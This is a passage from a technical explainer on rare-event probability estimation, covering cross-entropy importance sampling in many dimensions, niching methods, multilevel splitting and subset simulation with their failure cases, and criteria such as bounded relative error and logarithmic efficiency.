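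Even with the correct weights, an estimate from the last fitting round tends to be too high. The rounds stop only when at least a tenth of the runs fail, so a batch with an unusually large number of failures is more likely to be the last. This bias is negligible in the running example, where about 42 percent of the runs in round 4 fail, far more than the required tenth, but it may not be in other problems. A fresh sample avoids both this bias and the weighting problem, and fitting usually takes less computation than the final estimate. Kroese and colleagues suggest, for instance, 1,000 runs per round for fitting and 100,000 for the final estimate.

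### Too many inputs to fit

A normal proposal for 100 inputs has 100 means and 5,050 distinct variances and covariances. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2025) reports that the standard method works well up to about 10 inputs and deteriorates quickly beyond that, and that the covariance estimate limits its performance.

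The squared length of a typical draw is about $d$, the number of inputs, so a draw with a share $s$ of the total weight adds about $s \times d$ to the fitted variance in its own direction. With 100 inputs, a draw that holds 1 percent of the weight adds about 1, which is as large as the true variance of an input that doesn't affect failure. Beh and his co-authors prove that, as $d$ grows, the relative error of the fitted covariance vanishes if $d$ times the largest share goes to zero, and grows without limit if that product goes to infinity. They call the abrupt change between the two a phase transition.

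Larger samples also produce larger weights, so the sample size has to grow faster than the number of inputs, $d$. If $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the current proposal in any direction, a sample much larger than $d^{1/\lambda}$ is enough, and in unfavourable cases it is necessary. Ignoring constants, 100 inputs need about 10,000 draws when $\lambda$ is a half and 100 million when it is a quarter. A proposal that has adapted well to the failure region is narrow in at least one direction, so a good fit in one round makes the next fit harder. The theorem assumes that the failure probability does not shrink to zero as inputs are added, so it is only a guide for rare events.

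Their experiments are consistent with this. One uses a version of the running example with 100 inputs, where a run fails if the sum of the inputs, divided by 10, exceeds 5. Even with 10,000 fitting draws per round, the standard method diverged after the third round in most repetitions.

One remedy is to fit the variance in only a few directions and leave it at 1 in the rest. *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) proposes fitting it only in the direction of the current mean, which reduces the 5,050 numbers to one and requires no derivatives. This suits problems in which failure depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, because the mean of the failures then lies in the space spanned by those combinations. In tests by Beh and colleagues, it gave satisfactory results on the 100-input example and on a financial problem with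 334 inputs, but a problem with a curved failure boundary remained difficult. When the direction with the smallest fitted variance was used instead, the standard method had errors near 100 percent or did not converge.

If derivatives are available, they can supply the directions, as in *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (2022). Li and colleagues tested this version on a random process with 4,000 inputs. Its typical relative error stayed level as the event became rarer, unlike that of the standard tilt. A few repetitions had much larger errors than the rest, which they attribute to the overly narrow fit described above.

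Another remedy is to fit the proposal to samples from a *Markov chain*, which need no likelihood-ratio weights. The chain moves through the failure region in small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves it, so that in the long run it visits inputs in proportion to $g^*$. Kroese and colleagues tried this on 80 coins that each land heads with probability 0.1, estimating the probability of at least 48 heads, which is $8.1 \times 10^{-28}$. The standard method typically gave $3 \times 10^{-28}$, which is 63 percent too low, with a reported error of only 30 percent. The Markov chain version gave $7.96 \times 10^{-28}$ with a reported error of 1 percent, using a fifth as many draws for the fit.

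### Locking onto one failure region

Suppose again that runs fail above 5 and below −5. If the score is the distance from zero, a single normal distribution can cover both failure regions. Its fitted centre stays at 0 and its standard deviation grows to 5.2, which gives a relative variance of 27. Problems arise when one route to failure scores higher than another in the early iterations.

*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) gives an example with two standard normal inputs. A run fails if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first condition accounts for 99 percent of the failure probability, and the second is the running example. Initially, however, the score rises ten times as fast with the second input as with the first. The best early runs therefore have a large second input, and the proposal moves in that direction.

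*Improved cross-entropy* replaces the hard cut-off at each level with a smooth function of the score, so that every run contributes to the fit. In one test, with the two inputs spread over 100, its average estimate over 100 repetitions was $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$, which is close to the probability of the second kind of failure alone and less than 1 percent of the total. The estimates varied by only 24 percent between repetitions, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) likewise warns that a poor choice of family or an incomplete fit can cause an underestimate that nobody can detect.

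A mixture of several distributions can cover several failure regions, but the user has to choose how many components to include. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts with about 20 and adds a penalty that removes redundant ones during fitting. It also draws some samples from a heavy-tailed distribution to explore further out, and reduces that distribution's share as the fit improves. The paper reports more accurate and stable estimates than those from improved cross-entropy. However, the method can still fit components only in regions that some runs have already reached.

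*Niching importance sampling*, the method of Kinnear and DiazDelaO, searches for separate failure regions before fitting a sampling distribution. The name comes from evolutionary algorithms, where a niche is the neighbourhood of one local optimum. A Markov chain climbs from a random starting point towards failure, raising its level as it goes. To tell whether two points belong to the same niche, the method runs the simulator at their midpoint. If the midpoint scores lower than both points, this indicates a valley between them, and so two niches. The method keeps later chains out of niches that earlier ones have explored.

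Each failure found in this way starts a new chain that samples $g^*$ near that failure, and the method fits a mixture to all the chains. Chains rarely cross between regions, so the number of visits to a region does not reflect its probability under $g^*$, and the method corrects the mixture weights in a further step. It then estimates the failure probability from new draws from the mixture.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran each method 100 times on five problems. These are the average estimates for the versions with about 100 inputs:

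| Problem | Reference probability | Improved cross-entropy | Niching | Simulator runs for niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, one misleading | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9,400 |
| "Meatball" function, four niches | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 18,000 |
| Two masses on springs | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 18,700 |
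| Vehicle suspension | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 11,700 |
| Large portfolio loss | $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ | 14,300 |

Niching estimates varied by 10 to 12 percent between repetitions. For the meatball function, nearly all of the improved cross-entropy method's average estimate came from one repetition out of 100. The reported scatter of 995 percent is the largest possible for 100 non-negative numbers.

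The first four problems were deliberately hard for methods that climb level by level, so the table does not show how often such trouble arises in practice. On the portfolio problem, which has one region, improved cross-entropy was just as accurate with 8,200 runs. Niching also seems to underestimate slightly. In the first problem, where the exact answer is easy to calculate, its averages were 4 to 5 percent too low, more than chance would explain over 100 repetitions. By default the search stops after about ten starting failures, and Kinnear and DiazDelaO say an underestimate is almost guaranteed if there are more important regions than the limit allows.

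### The same loop as an optimiser

Rubinstein soon noticed that sampling, keeping the best runs and refitting can also maximise a function. In an example from de Boer and colleagues, the method has to recover a hidden ten-digit string of zeros and ones, and the only feedback is how many digits of each guess match. Each round makes 50 guesses, keeps roughly the best tenth, and sets the probability of a one in each position to the fraction of the kept guesses that have a one there. After three rounds, the probabilities matched the hidden string exactly.

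The optimiser leaves out the likelihood ratio. Its starting distribution is arbitrary, so there is no base distribution to correct for. This makes it suitable for falsification, where the goal is to find any failure, and explains why the method's name appears in work on both finding failures and estimating their probability. In the running example, the unweighted version moves the centre by about 1.75 every round, to 1.75, 3.51 and 5.26, and continues moving it in later rounds. After three rounds, 60 percent of its draws are failures, although the failure probability is still one in 3.5 million.

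## How do multilevel splitting and subset simulation work, and when do they fail?

Multilevel splitting approaches the failure region through a series of levels, as the cross-entropy method does, but it keeps the base distribution throughout and so needs no likelihood ratios. Let $A_1 \supset A_2 \supset \dots \supset A_m$ be the sets of runs whose scores pass higher and higher levels, with $A_m$ as the failure region. A run can belong to one of these sets only if it belongs to all the earlier ones, so

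$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2\mid A_1)\cdots P(A_m\mid A_{m-1}).$$

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates the formula with coin tosses. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but each head has a probability of one half given the heads before it.

In most problems the conditional probabilities are unknown, and estimating $P(A_2\mid A_1)$ requires runs that have already passed the first level. How to produce these runs depends on when randomness enters the simulator.

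### Copying trajectories

In many simulators, random events occur throughout the run, such as customers arriving, components breaking, or particles changing direction. When such a run reaches a level, the program can save the run's state and start several copies from there, which diverge because each uses new random numbers. A partly written response from a language model can branch in the same way.

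Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described this idea in 1951 for particles passing through a material. A particle that enters a more important region splits into two, each with half the weight. In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano published a version for telecommunications networks called RESTART, in which a run splits every time it crosses a level, even one it has crossed before. The extra copies merge when they fall back below the level.

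In the simplest scheme, every run that reaches a new level splits into $R$ copies. The estimate of $p$ is the number of copies that end in failure, divided by the number there would be if every run had reached every level. If each copy reaches the next level with probability $q$, an average of $Rq$ of the $R$ copies do so. The population of runs tends to die out if $Rq$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) prove in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* that $R \approx 1/q$ is the best choice when both variance and computing time are considered.

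For a one-in-a-million event with six levels and $q = 0.1$, their formulas give the following amounts of simulation, measured in stretches. Each stretch follows one copy from one level until it reaches the next or dies out.

| Copies at each level | Stretches needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 111 million |
| 2 | 4.4 million |
| 5 | 112,000 |
| 10 | 32,400 |
| 20 | 112,000 |
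| 50 | 4.4 million |

Being off by a factor of two in either direction reduces efficiency only slightly compared with the gain over plain Monte Carlo. The *fixed effort* variant avoids choosing $R$ by starting the same number of runs at every level, from states picked among those that reached it.

### Moving fixed inputs

In structural engineering, the only random quantities are often inputs drawn before the run starts, such as the strength of a beam and the load on it. A copy of such a run would only repeat the original. This is true of the running example, where the single input is also the score.

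In 2001, Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published a solution called *subset simulation*. It generates new inputs above a level using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which means sampling with Markov chains like those in the previous section. Suppose the level in the running example is 3.09 and the chain is at 3.2. The program proposes a nearby value, say 3.6. The normal density there is 26 percent of the density at 3.2, so the program accepts the move with probability 0.26 and otherwise stays at 3.2. If it proposes 2.9, it also stays at 3.2, because 2.9 is below the level.

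The full algorithm, as Zuev presents it, has five steps:

1. Draw $n$ inputs from the base distribution and run the simulator on each.
2. Set the next level so that the best 10 percent of the samples pass it. These samples are the *seeds*.
3. Start a Markov chain from each seed, rejecting any move that falls below the level. Ten values per chain, including the seed, bring the number of samples back to $n$.
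4. If fewer than 10 percent of the new samples are failures, return to step 2.
5. Otherwise stop. With $L$ levels, the estimate is $0.1^L$ times the fraction of failures in the last sample.

The Markov chains don't need the usual warm-up period to reach their intended distribution, which is the base distribution restricted to the region above the current level. The seeds already follow this distribution because they are inputs that passed that level.

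The standard Metropolis algorithm works poorly with many inputs. With 100 standard normal inputs and moves of about one standard deviation in each, a candidate point typically has a density around $e^{50}$ times lower than the current point, so the chain would almost never move. Au and Beck's *modified Metropolis* algorithm applies the density test to each input separately, and about 70 percent of the individual changes pass. The program then checks the combined candidate against the level only once. Zuev used this algorithm on a problem with 1,000 inputs.

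### The relative error

In the running example with 1,000 samples per level, the levels fall near 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. About 28.7 percent of the last set of samples exceeds 5, so the estimated failure probability is $0.1^6 \times 0.287 = 2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. The first set takes 1,000 runs, and each of the six later sets takes 900 because the seeds' scores are already known, for a total of 6,400 runs.

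If the estimates at different levels are independent, their relative variances approximately add:

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{1-p_1}{n\,p_1} + \sum_{k=2}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}\,(1+\gamma_k).$$

Here $\delta$ is the relative error, $p_k$ is the $k$-th conditional probability, and $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly draws from the same chain are correlated. A sample of $n$ correlated draws is only as informative as $n/(1+\gamma_k)$ independent ones. The first term has no $1+\gamma_k$ factor because the draws in the first sample are independent.

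Setting every $\gamma_k$ to zero gives the best case. Each of the six factors of 0.1 then contributes 0.009 to the squared relative error, and the last factor contributes 0.0025. The total is 0.0565, which gives a relative error of 24 percent. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 62 million runs to match this.

Real chains do worse. With the standard moves, whose spread equals that of the base distribution, the chains accept only about 15 percent of proposals at the last level, so many samples are exact repeats. Acceptance is this low because most of the probability above 4.75 lies in a layer about 0.2 thick. Zuev recommends adjusting the spread so that the chains accept between 30 and 50 percent of proposals. If $\gamma_k$ were 2 at every level, the relative error would be 39 percent.

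The formula also ignores correlation between levels, which arises because the seeds at one level are survivors from the previous one. If the correlation were perfect, the relative errors would add instead of their squares, and the overall relative error would rise from 24 percent to 62 percent even with $\gamma_k = 0$.

For this small problem, importance sampling with a well-placed proposal, centred at 5, reached 2.4 percent error with 10,000 samples, while subset simulation would need at least 630,000 runs for the same accuracy. The advantage of subset simulation is that the user doesn't need to know where the failure region is or choose a family of distributions to fit. Its intermediate levels can also be useful, because they are common enough that real data may exist to check them.

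For a given number of levels, the sum in the formula is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) makes this point, and treats subset simulation and *adaptive multilevel splitting*, a method due to Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader, as the same method. Adaptive multilevel splitting often takes much smaller steps, however, discarding only the worst few samples, perhaps just one, and replacing them with new samples above the worst discarded score. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) shows that, if the replacements are perfect independent draws, the variance approaches $-p^2 \ln p / n$. In the running example, 1,000 samples then give a relative error of 12 percent for about 16,000 runs, compared with 15 percent for subset simulation with as many runs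 under the same ideal conditions. However, replacing one sample at a time makes it hard to use many processors.

### Which versions are unbiased?

Splitting trajectories at fixed levels gives an unbiased estimate whatever the score, because the copies' weights sum to the weight of the original trajectory. Adaptive methods are harder to analyse because they use the same samples to set the levels and to compute the estimate. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that adaptive multilevel splitting is still unbiased, however many samples it discards at each step, provided that the replacements are exact draws from the distribution above the level.

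*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends the result to simulated trajectories and warns that details of the splitting step strongly affect the quality of the estimates. One such detail is how ties are handled. When time advances in discrete steps, several trajectories can reach the same maximum score, and discarding only some of them biases the estimate.

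Subset simulation is only asymptotically unbiased. Its relative bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and its relative error in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with enough samples the bias becomes negligible next to the random error. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects that these asymptotic rates don't determine the bias for any particular $n$, and that the bias could build up from level to level. Zuev's test is mildly reassuring. Failure meant that the sum of 1,000 inputs exceeded a threshold, and the average of 100 subset simulation estimates almost matched the exact probability down to about $10^{-10}$. But that problem has a single failure region and a score that guides samples directly toward it.

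### What makes a good score?

For trajectories, the ideal score is the probability that the run will eventually fail, given its current state, which chemists who simulate molecules call the *committor*. With this score, all runs that have just reached a level have the same chance of failing, so it doesn't matter which ones the program copies. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018) confirms that the committor gives the smallest possible variance when the number of runs is large. But its value at the starting state is $p$ itself, and computing it everywhere is much harder than estimating $p$, so it is mainly a target to approximate, like the perfect proposal in importance sampling.

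When the inputs are fixed, the run either fails or doesn't, so even the committor, the ideal importance function, is 0 or 1 and provides no intermediate levels.

Glasserman and his co-authors show that splitting can work poorly when the score leaves out part of the system's state. In their test, customers pass through two queues in turn, and the rare event is that the second queue reaches a given length before the system empties. The obvious score is the length of the second queue, which works well when the second server is the bottleneck but not when the first one is. In that case, the second queue usually gets long because the first queue grows long and then drains into it. Since the score ignores the first queue, most of the copies start from states in which the first queue is nearly empty, and these copies have little chance of reaching the target.

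For a length of 20, the estimate was still accurate. For a length of 100, it was $7.9 \times 10^{-32}$, a factor of 40 below the true probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-30}$, although the error bar of 188 percent did indicate that the estimate was unreliable. Glasserman and colleagues conclude that in several dimensions, splitting may require the same knowledge of how failures happen that importance sampling does.

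*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* shows that, under its assumptions, even the worst score at most doubles the variance of plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples. In importance sampling, by contrast, a badly chosen proposal can make the variance infinite. But the bound for splitting is weak, because plain Monte Carlo estimates rare events so poorly. In the running example with 1,000 samples, the bound allows a relative error of about 8,400 percent.

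### Breitung's counterexamples

Breitung's paper (journal version 2019) collects small problems with two inputs on which subset simulation goes wrong. The best known is the piecewise linear problem, the two-route example from the previous section. Its score at first rises faster with the second input, which is less important, but further out it rises faster with the first.

The exact levels can be worked out from the normal distribution, and they reveal where the method loses its way:

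| Level | A sample passes if the first input exceeds | or the second exceeds | Share of the probability from the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.62 | 49% |
| 2 | 3.73 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 3.81 | 3.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Failure | 4 | 5 | 99% |

At level 2, very few samples remain on the route that accounts for most of the failure probability. With 500 samples per level there are 50 seeds, and on average only 0.5 of them have a large first input. If none do, the chains move toward failure along the second input, and the estimate ends up near $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, although the true value is $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$.

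Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, ran ordinary subset simulation 100 times on this problem with 500 samples per level. In 77 runs, no samples reached the neighbourhood of the most likely failure. The other 23 tended to overestimate the failure probability, because a lucky seed at level 2 represents more probability than it should. The average of all 100 estimates was $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, fairly close to the true value, but almost no individual estimate was close, so the method's near-unbiasedness is little use to an analyst who runs it once.

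The problem here comes from the choice of score, not the failure region. If the score were the larger of the first input minus 4 and the second minus 5, the first input would dominate from the start. Breitung gives a separate example to show that two scores for the same failure region can lead to different answers, one of them about a hundred times too low. That example does not seem to work as printed. The score is the smaller of two terms, and near the origin the term that supposedly misleads the method is about 0.5 while the other is about 5, so the samples should follow the smaller term to the correct region. The piecewise linear problem illustrates the same point without this difficulty.

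Another of Breitung's examples has four equally likely failure regions. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four only nine times. It found three in 29 runs, two in 11 and one in the remaining run. Missing regions does not cause a systematic underestimate here, although Breitung warns that it could. The problem is symmetric, so the chance of moving up from one level to the next is the same in all four regions, and samples from any one of them give the right conditional probabilities.

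The same reasoning applies to the two-sided version of the running example, with failures above 5 and below −5. If the score is the distance from zero and all the samples below zero die out after the first level, the estimate still covers both tails, whereas importance sampling centred at 5 gave only half the probability. Losing a region biases a subset simulation run only if that region's chances of reaching failure differ from those of the regions that remain. Even without this bias, the run can miss some of the ways a structure can fail, which matters to an engineer who wants to find them all.

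Breitung also objects more generally that subset simulation assumes the pattern near the centre of the distribution continues further out, and that its output doesn't show when this assumption is wrong. Au and Yu Wang, in a textbook on the method, suggest looking for sharp bends in the curve of estimated probability against level. Breitung replies that such curves cannot in general reveal the geometry of the failure region. He recommends using subset simulation only when a different method, such as a search for the most likely failure points from several starting positions, can confirm the result.

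### Confidence intervals

Users of subset simulation often use the relative error to compute the standard 95 percent confidence interval, which assumes that repeated estimates are normally distributed. Breitung checked this assumption by running subset simulation 500 times on a different problem, in which failure means that the product of two normal inputs exceeds a threshold. The estimates were clearly skewed, but their logarithms were close to normal.

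This is to be expected from a product of many uncertain factors, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums tend towards a normal distribution. At a relative error of 24 percent, the choice of interval makes only a moderate difference. The ordinary interval extends from 53 to 147 percent of the estimate, and an interval based on logarithms from about 63 to 158 percent. At a relative error of 62 percent, the ordinary interval includes negative probabilities.

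In the piecewise linear problem, the estimates fall into two separate clusters, and a single run in one cluster contains no information about the other. Working with logarithms does not solve this.

### Replies to the counterexamples

Repeating the whole calculation reduces the risk of missing the important region. In the piecewise linear problem, about 23 percent of runs find that region, so the chance that all of them miss it is about 27 percent with five runs, 7 percent with ten and 0.5 percent with twenty. A very high estimate among several low ones is a clear warning that the low runs may have missed the region, and the average is then a better summary than the median. Repetition helps less when only one run in a thousand finds the region. Using more samples per level also helps. With 10,000 instead of 500, about ten seeds at level 2 would have a large first input. But Kinnear and DiazDelaO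 point out that an analyst who treats the simulator as a black box can't know in advance how many samples are enough.

Their own method, *branching subset simulation*, is designed to keep different routes apart. At each level, it applies the midpoint test from the previous section to pairs of samples and uses the results to sort the samples into groups. It then divides the input space according to these groups and continues a separate subset simulation in each part, with the best samples in that part as seeds. The final estimate is the sum over all parts.

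In the piecewise linear problem, the division can happen after the first sample, while the important route is still well represented. The samples with a large first input are then compared only with one another and survive level 2. For the same number of simulator runs, branching gave more accurate estimates than the ordinary method at every setting Kinnear and DiazDelaO tested. Branching was still more accurate when they added 48 irrelevant inputs, although it performed less well than before. It can create so many branches that some receive no Markov chains, and it cannot separate a route that none of its samples has entered.

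*Niching subset simulation*, published in 2025, combines subset simulation with the niching techniques from the previous section. In their paper on niching importance sampling, Kinnear and DiazDelaO also classify an older method, which adds a bulge to the score, as niching because it helps find more than one optimum. Other researchers have changed how seeds are chosen so that lower-scoring samples can be included, or fitted a fast approximation of the simulator in each part of the input space. All of these methods use some runs for exploration that the original method would have used to reach higher scores, which is wasteful if there is only one route to failure.

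### Scores that take time into account

A better score can prevent the problem, and for some systems a program can derive one from the model. The usual method works backwards from failure to count the fewest events, such as breakdowns and repairs, needed to reach it from each state. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, from July 2026, covers systems for which this count is misleading because the timing of events also matters.

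Its first example is a system with a mains connection and a backup power supply. The system fails only if the mains fails while the backup is broken. The backup breaks after 9.8 to 12 units of time and a repair takes at most 0.1, while the mains lasts 18 to 20. The shortest path to failure has four events: the backup breaks, returns to service and breaks again, and then the mains fails. If the program draws 9.9 for the backup and 19.9 for the mains, this path is possible. If it draws 9.9 and 18.4, the mains fails too early and the system is at least 14 events from failure, but a score that ignores the timers has the same value in both cases.

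If the score includes the drawn times, a run must draw several favourable times at once to score highly. The paper solves this problem by *resampling*, which fixes only the elapsed time and redraws the remaining time from its conditional distribution. This leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score can then use the most favourable times that are still possible, so both starting points above are four events from failure. For timers without an upper limit, the paper proves that this score reduces to the simple count, which takes less computation.

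When failure counts only if it happens before a deadline, the program can also stop any run that no longer has time to fail. The estimate stays unbiased if the backward search has covered all the relevant states.

The paper tests 13 scores on two models of repairable systems and one queueing model, with 20 minutes of computing for each estimate. The failure probabilities range from $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$ to $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Taking account of the timers clearly helped in the smaller repairable system, resampling helped most in the larger one, and stopping hopeless runs helped most in the queue. Even so, in the larger repairable system, one score that used both the timers and the deadline typically gave a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 47 percent of the true probability. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee of these gains, and its experiments do not separate the benefit of a more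 informative score from the time needed to compute it.

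## How is an estimator's accuracy judged as the event gets rarer?

An estimator that works well at a threshold of 5 may do badly at 10. To compare methods, researchers take a family of problems in which the event gets steadily rarer, for instance by raising the threshold in the running example, and ask how fast the relative error of a single run grows. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, use Chebyshev's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution, to turn this into a number of runs. To land within a fraction $\delta$ of $p$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is enough to have

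$$n \approx \frac{\mathrm{RE}^2}{\delta^2\alpha},$$

where RE is the relative error of one run. With $\delta$ and $\alpha$ fixed, the number of runs grows in proportion to the relative variance.

### Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency

Let $Y$ be the output of one run, so that its mean is $p$. In importance sampling, $Y$ is the likelihood ratio if the run fails and 0 otherwise. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if

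$$\limsup_{p\to 0}\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}}{p} < \infty.$$

This promises that some fixed number of runs gives the required accuracy however rare the event becomes. *Logarithmic efficiency*, also called asymptotic optimality, is a weaker property:

$$\lim_{p\to 0}\frac{\ln \mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{\ln p} = 2.$$

The limit cannot exceed 2, because $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ is at least $p^2$. Under this property, the number of runs may grow, but more slowly than $p^{-a}$ for any positive $a$.

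Plain Monte Carlo has neither property. Each sample $Y$ is 0 or 1, so $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] = p$ and the ratio of logarithms is 1 at every $p$.

The standard tilt, with the proposal centred at the threshold $x$, has second moment $e^{x^2}P(Z>2x)$. For large $x$, the normal tail $P(Z>x)$ is close to $e^{-x^2/2}/(x\sqrt{2\pi})$. Substituting this in both places gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}{p^2} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{2}\,x \approx 1.25\,x.$$

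This grows without limit, so the tilt does not have bounded relative error. But $x$ itself grows only like the square root of $\ln(1/p)$, so the tilt is logarithmically efficient. Exact values show how mild the growth is:

| Threshold | Failure probability | Relative variance per run | Runs for a 10% error | Ratio of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5.7 | 570 | 1.87 |
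| 10 | $7.6 \times 10^{-24}$ | 12 | 1,200 | 1.95 |
| 20 | $2.8 \times 10^{-89}$ | 24 | 2,400 | 1.98 |

The shifted exponential proposal does better than bounded relative error, because its relative variance tends to zero as the threshold rises, falling from 0.005 at a threshold of 5 to 0.0004 at 10. L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues prove in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation* that an estimator with this *vanishing relative error* draws from the perfect proposal in the limit.

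All of these properties describe how an estimator behaves as $p \to 0$, so they don't guarantee that it is accurate at any particular $p$. For example, an estimator has bounded relative error even if its relative variance is a billion at every $p$.

### Counting the work

The definitions above count runs and ignore how long each run takes. The work-normalised versions multiply the variance by $t$, the expected computing time per run. Tuffin, L'Ecuyer and Sandmann, in *Robustness Properties for Simulations of Highly Reliable Systems*, define the relative efficiency of an estimator as

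$$\frac{p^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,t}$$

and ask that it stay above some positive limit as $p$ goes to zero. The total computing time for a given accuracy is then bounded. For work-normalised logarithmic efficiency, the total time may grow, but more slowly than any negative power of $p$.

Splitting shows why this matters. Suppose each level has a conditional probability of $q = 0.1$ and every run that reaches a level splits into $R$ copies. For one starting run and $m$ levels, the relative variance and the expected number of stretches between levels are

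$$\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}(Rq)^{-k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}(Rq)^{k}.$$

With 20 copies, the relative variance never exceeds 18, so the estimator has bounded relative error. But the work is $2^m - 1$ stretches, which is 63 for a one-in-a-million event and 4,095 for a one-in-a-trillion event. The work grows roughly as $p^{-0.3}$, so the estimator isn't even logarithmically efficient when the work is taken into account.

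With 10 copies, the relative variance is $9m$ and the work is $m$ stretches, so the total effort, which is their product, is $9m^2$. Since $m$ is proportional to $\ln(1/p)$, squaring the probability doubles the number of levels and quadruples the total effort. Splitting with 10 copies is therefore logarithmically efficient after work normalisation, though the total effort still grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

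That result holds only if the conditional probabilities stay away from zero as levels are added and $R$ stays close to $1/q$. Runs that enter a level in different states must also have similar chances of going on to fail, which they did not in the two-queue test of the previous section. Finally, the computing time for a stretch must not grow like a power of $1/p$.

Work normalisation can also mislead, because it uses only the average computing time. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that if computing times vary enough, the chance of finishing even one run within a fixed time limit may go to zero as the event gets rarer.

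### The error bar is also an estimate

An analyst does not know $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and has to estimate it from the same draws as $p$. Tuffin and colleagues describe what often happens with rare events: the estimated variance is orders of magnitude too small with high probability, and enormous with a very small probability. For $n$ independent draws, the variance of the estimated variance $S^2$ is

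$$\mathrm{Var}(S^2) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-p)^4\big] - \frac{n-3}{n-1}\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)^2\right),$$

so the reliability of an error bar depends on the fourth moment of $Y$.

For this reason, L'Ecuyer and colleagues extend both criteria to higher moments. An estimator has a *bounded relative moment of order* $k$ if $\mathbb{E}[Y^k]/p^k$ stays bounded, and it is logarithmically efficient of order $k$ if $\ln\mathbb{E}[Y^k]/(k\ln p)$ tends to 1. Setting $k=2$ recovers the earlier definitions. If the relative moment of order 4 is bounded and the standard deviation shrinks no faster than $p$, the estimated variance also has bounded relative error.

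The tilt passes the logarithmic test at order 4 because its fourth relative moment grows only like $x^3$. At a threshold of 5, that moment is 568, and with 10,000 draws the formula gives a relative error of 3.2 percent for the estimated variance. The reported error of 2.4 percent is therefore accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

L'Ecuyer and colleagues also give a small reliability example in which the second and fourth moments behave quite differently. A system has two components of type A and two of type B, and it fails when both components of either type are down. The goal is to estimate the probability that the system fails before the repair crew gets all four components working again. The probabilities in the example depend on a parameter $\varepsilon$, which can be set to 0.1 for illustration.

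The first component to break is almost always of type A, and the other type A component then breaks before the repair with probability $\varepsilon^6$, or one in a million. The first breakdown is of type B with probability $\varepsilon^{12}$, and the second follows with probability $\varepsilon^2$, so this route has probability $10^{-14}$, a hundred-millionth of the total. The proposal makes the second breakdown nearly certain in both cases but does not change the probabilities for the first.

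Nearly every draw then has a weight close to $p$. The type B route turns up once in $10^{12}$ draws with a weight of about 0.01, which is 10,000 times $p$. It adds about $\varepsilon^{12-4k}$ to the relative moment of order $k$. For $k=2$ this contribution is 0.0001 and vanishes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the relative error goes to zero. For $k=4$ it is 10,000 and grows without limit, so the relative fourth moment does too. Raising the probability of a type B first breakdown from $\varepsilon^{12}$ to $\varepsilon^8$ lowers that route's weight to about $p$ and fixes the problem for moments of every order.

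At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, the defect is harmless, and the fourth-moment test rejects an error bar that is almost always right. The formula gives a relative error of nearly 10,000 percent for the variance estimated from 10,000 draws. But those draws almost never include the type B route, and without it the estimated variance is typically only about 1 percent too low.

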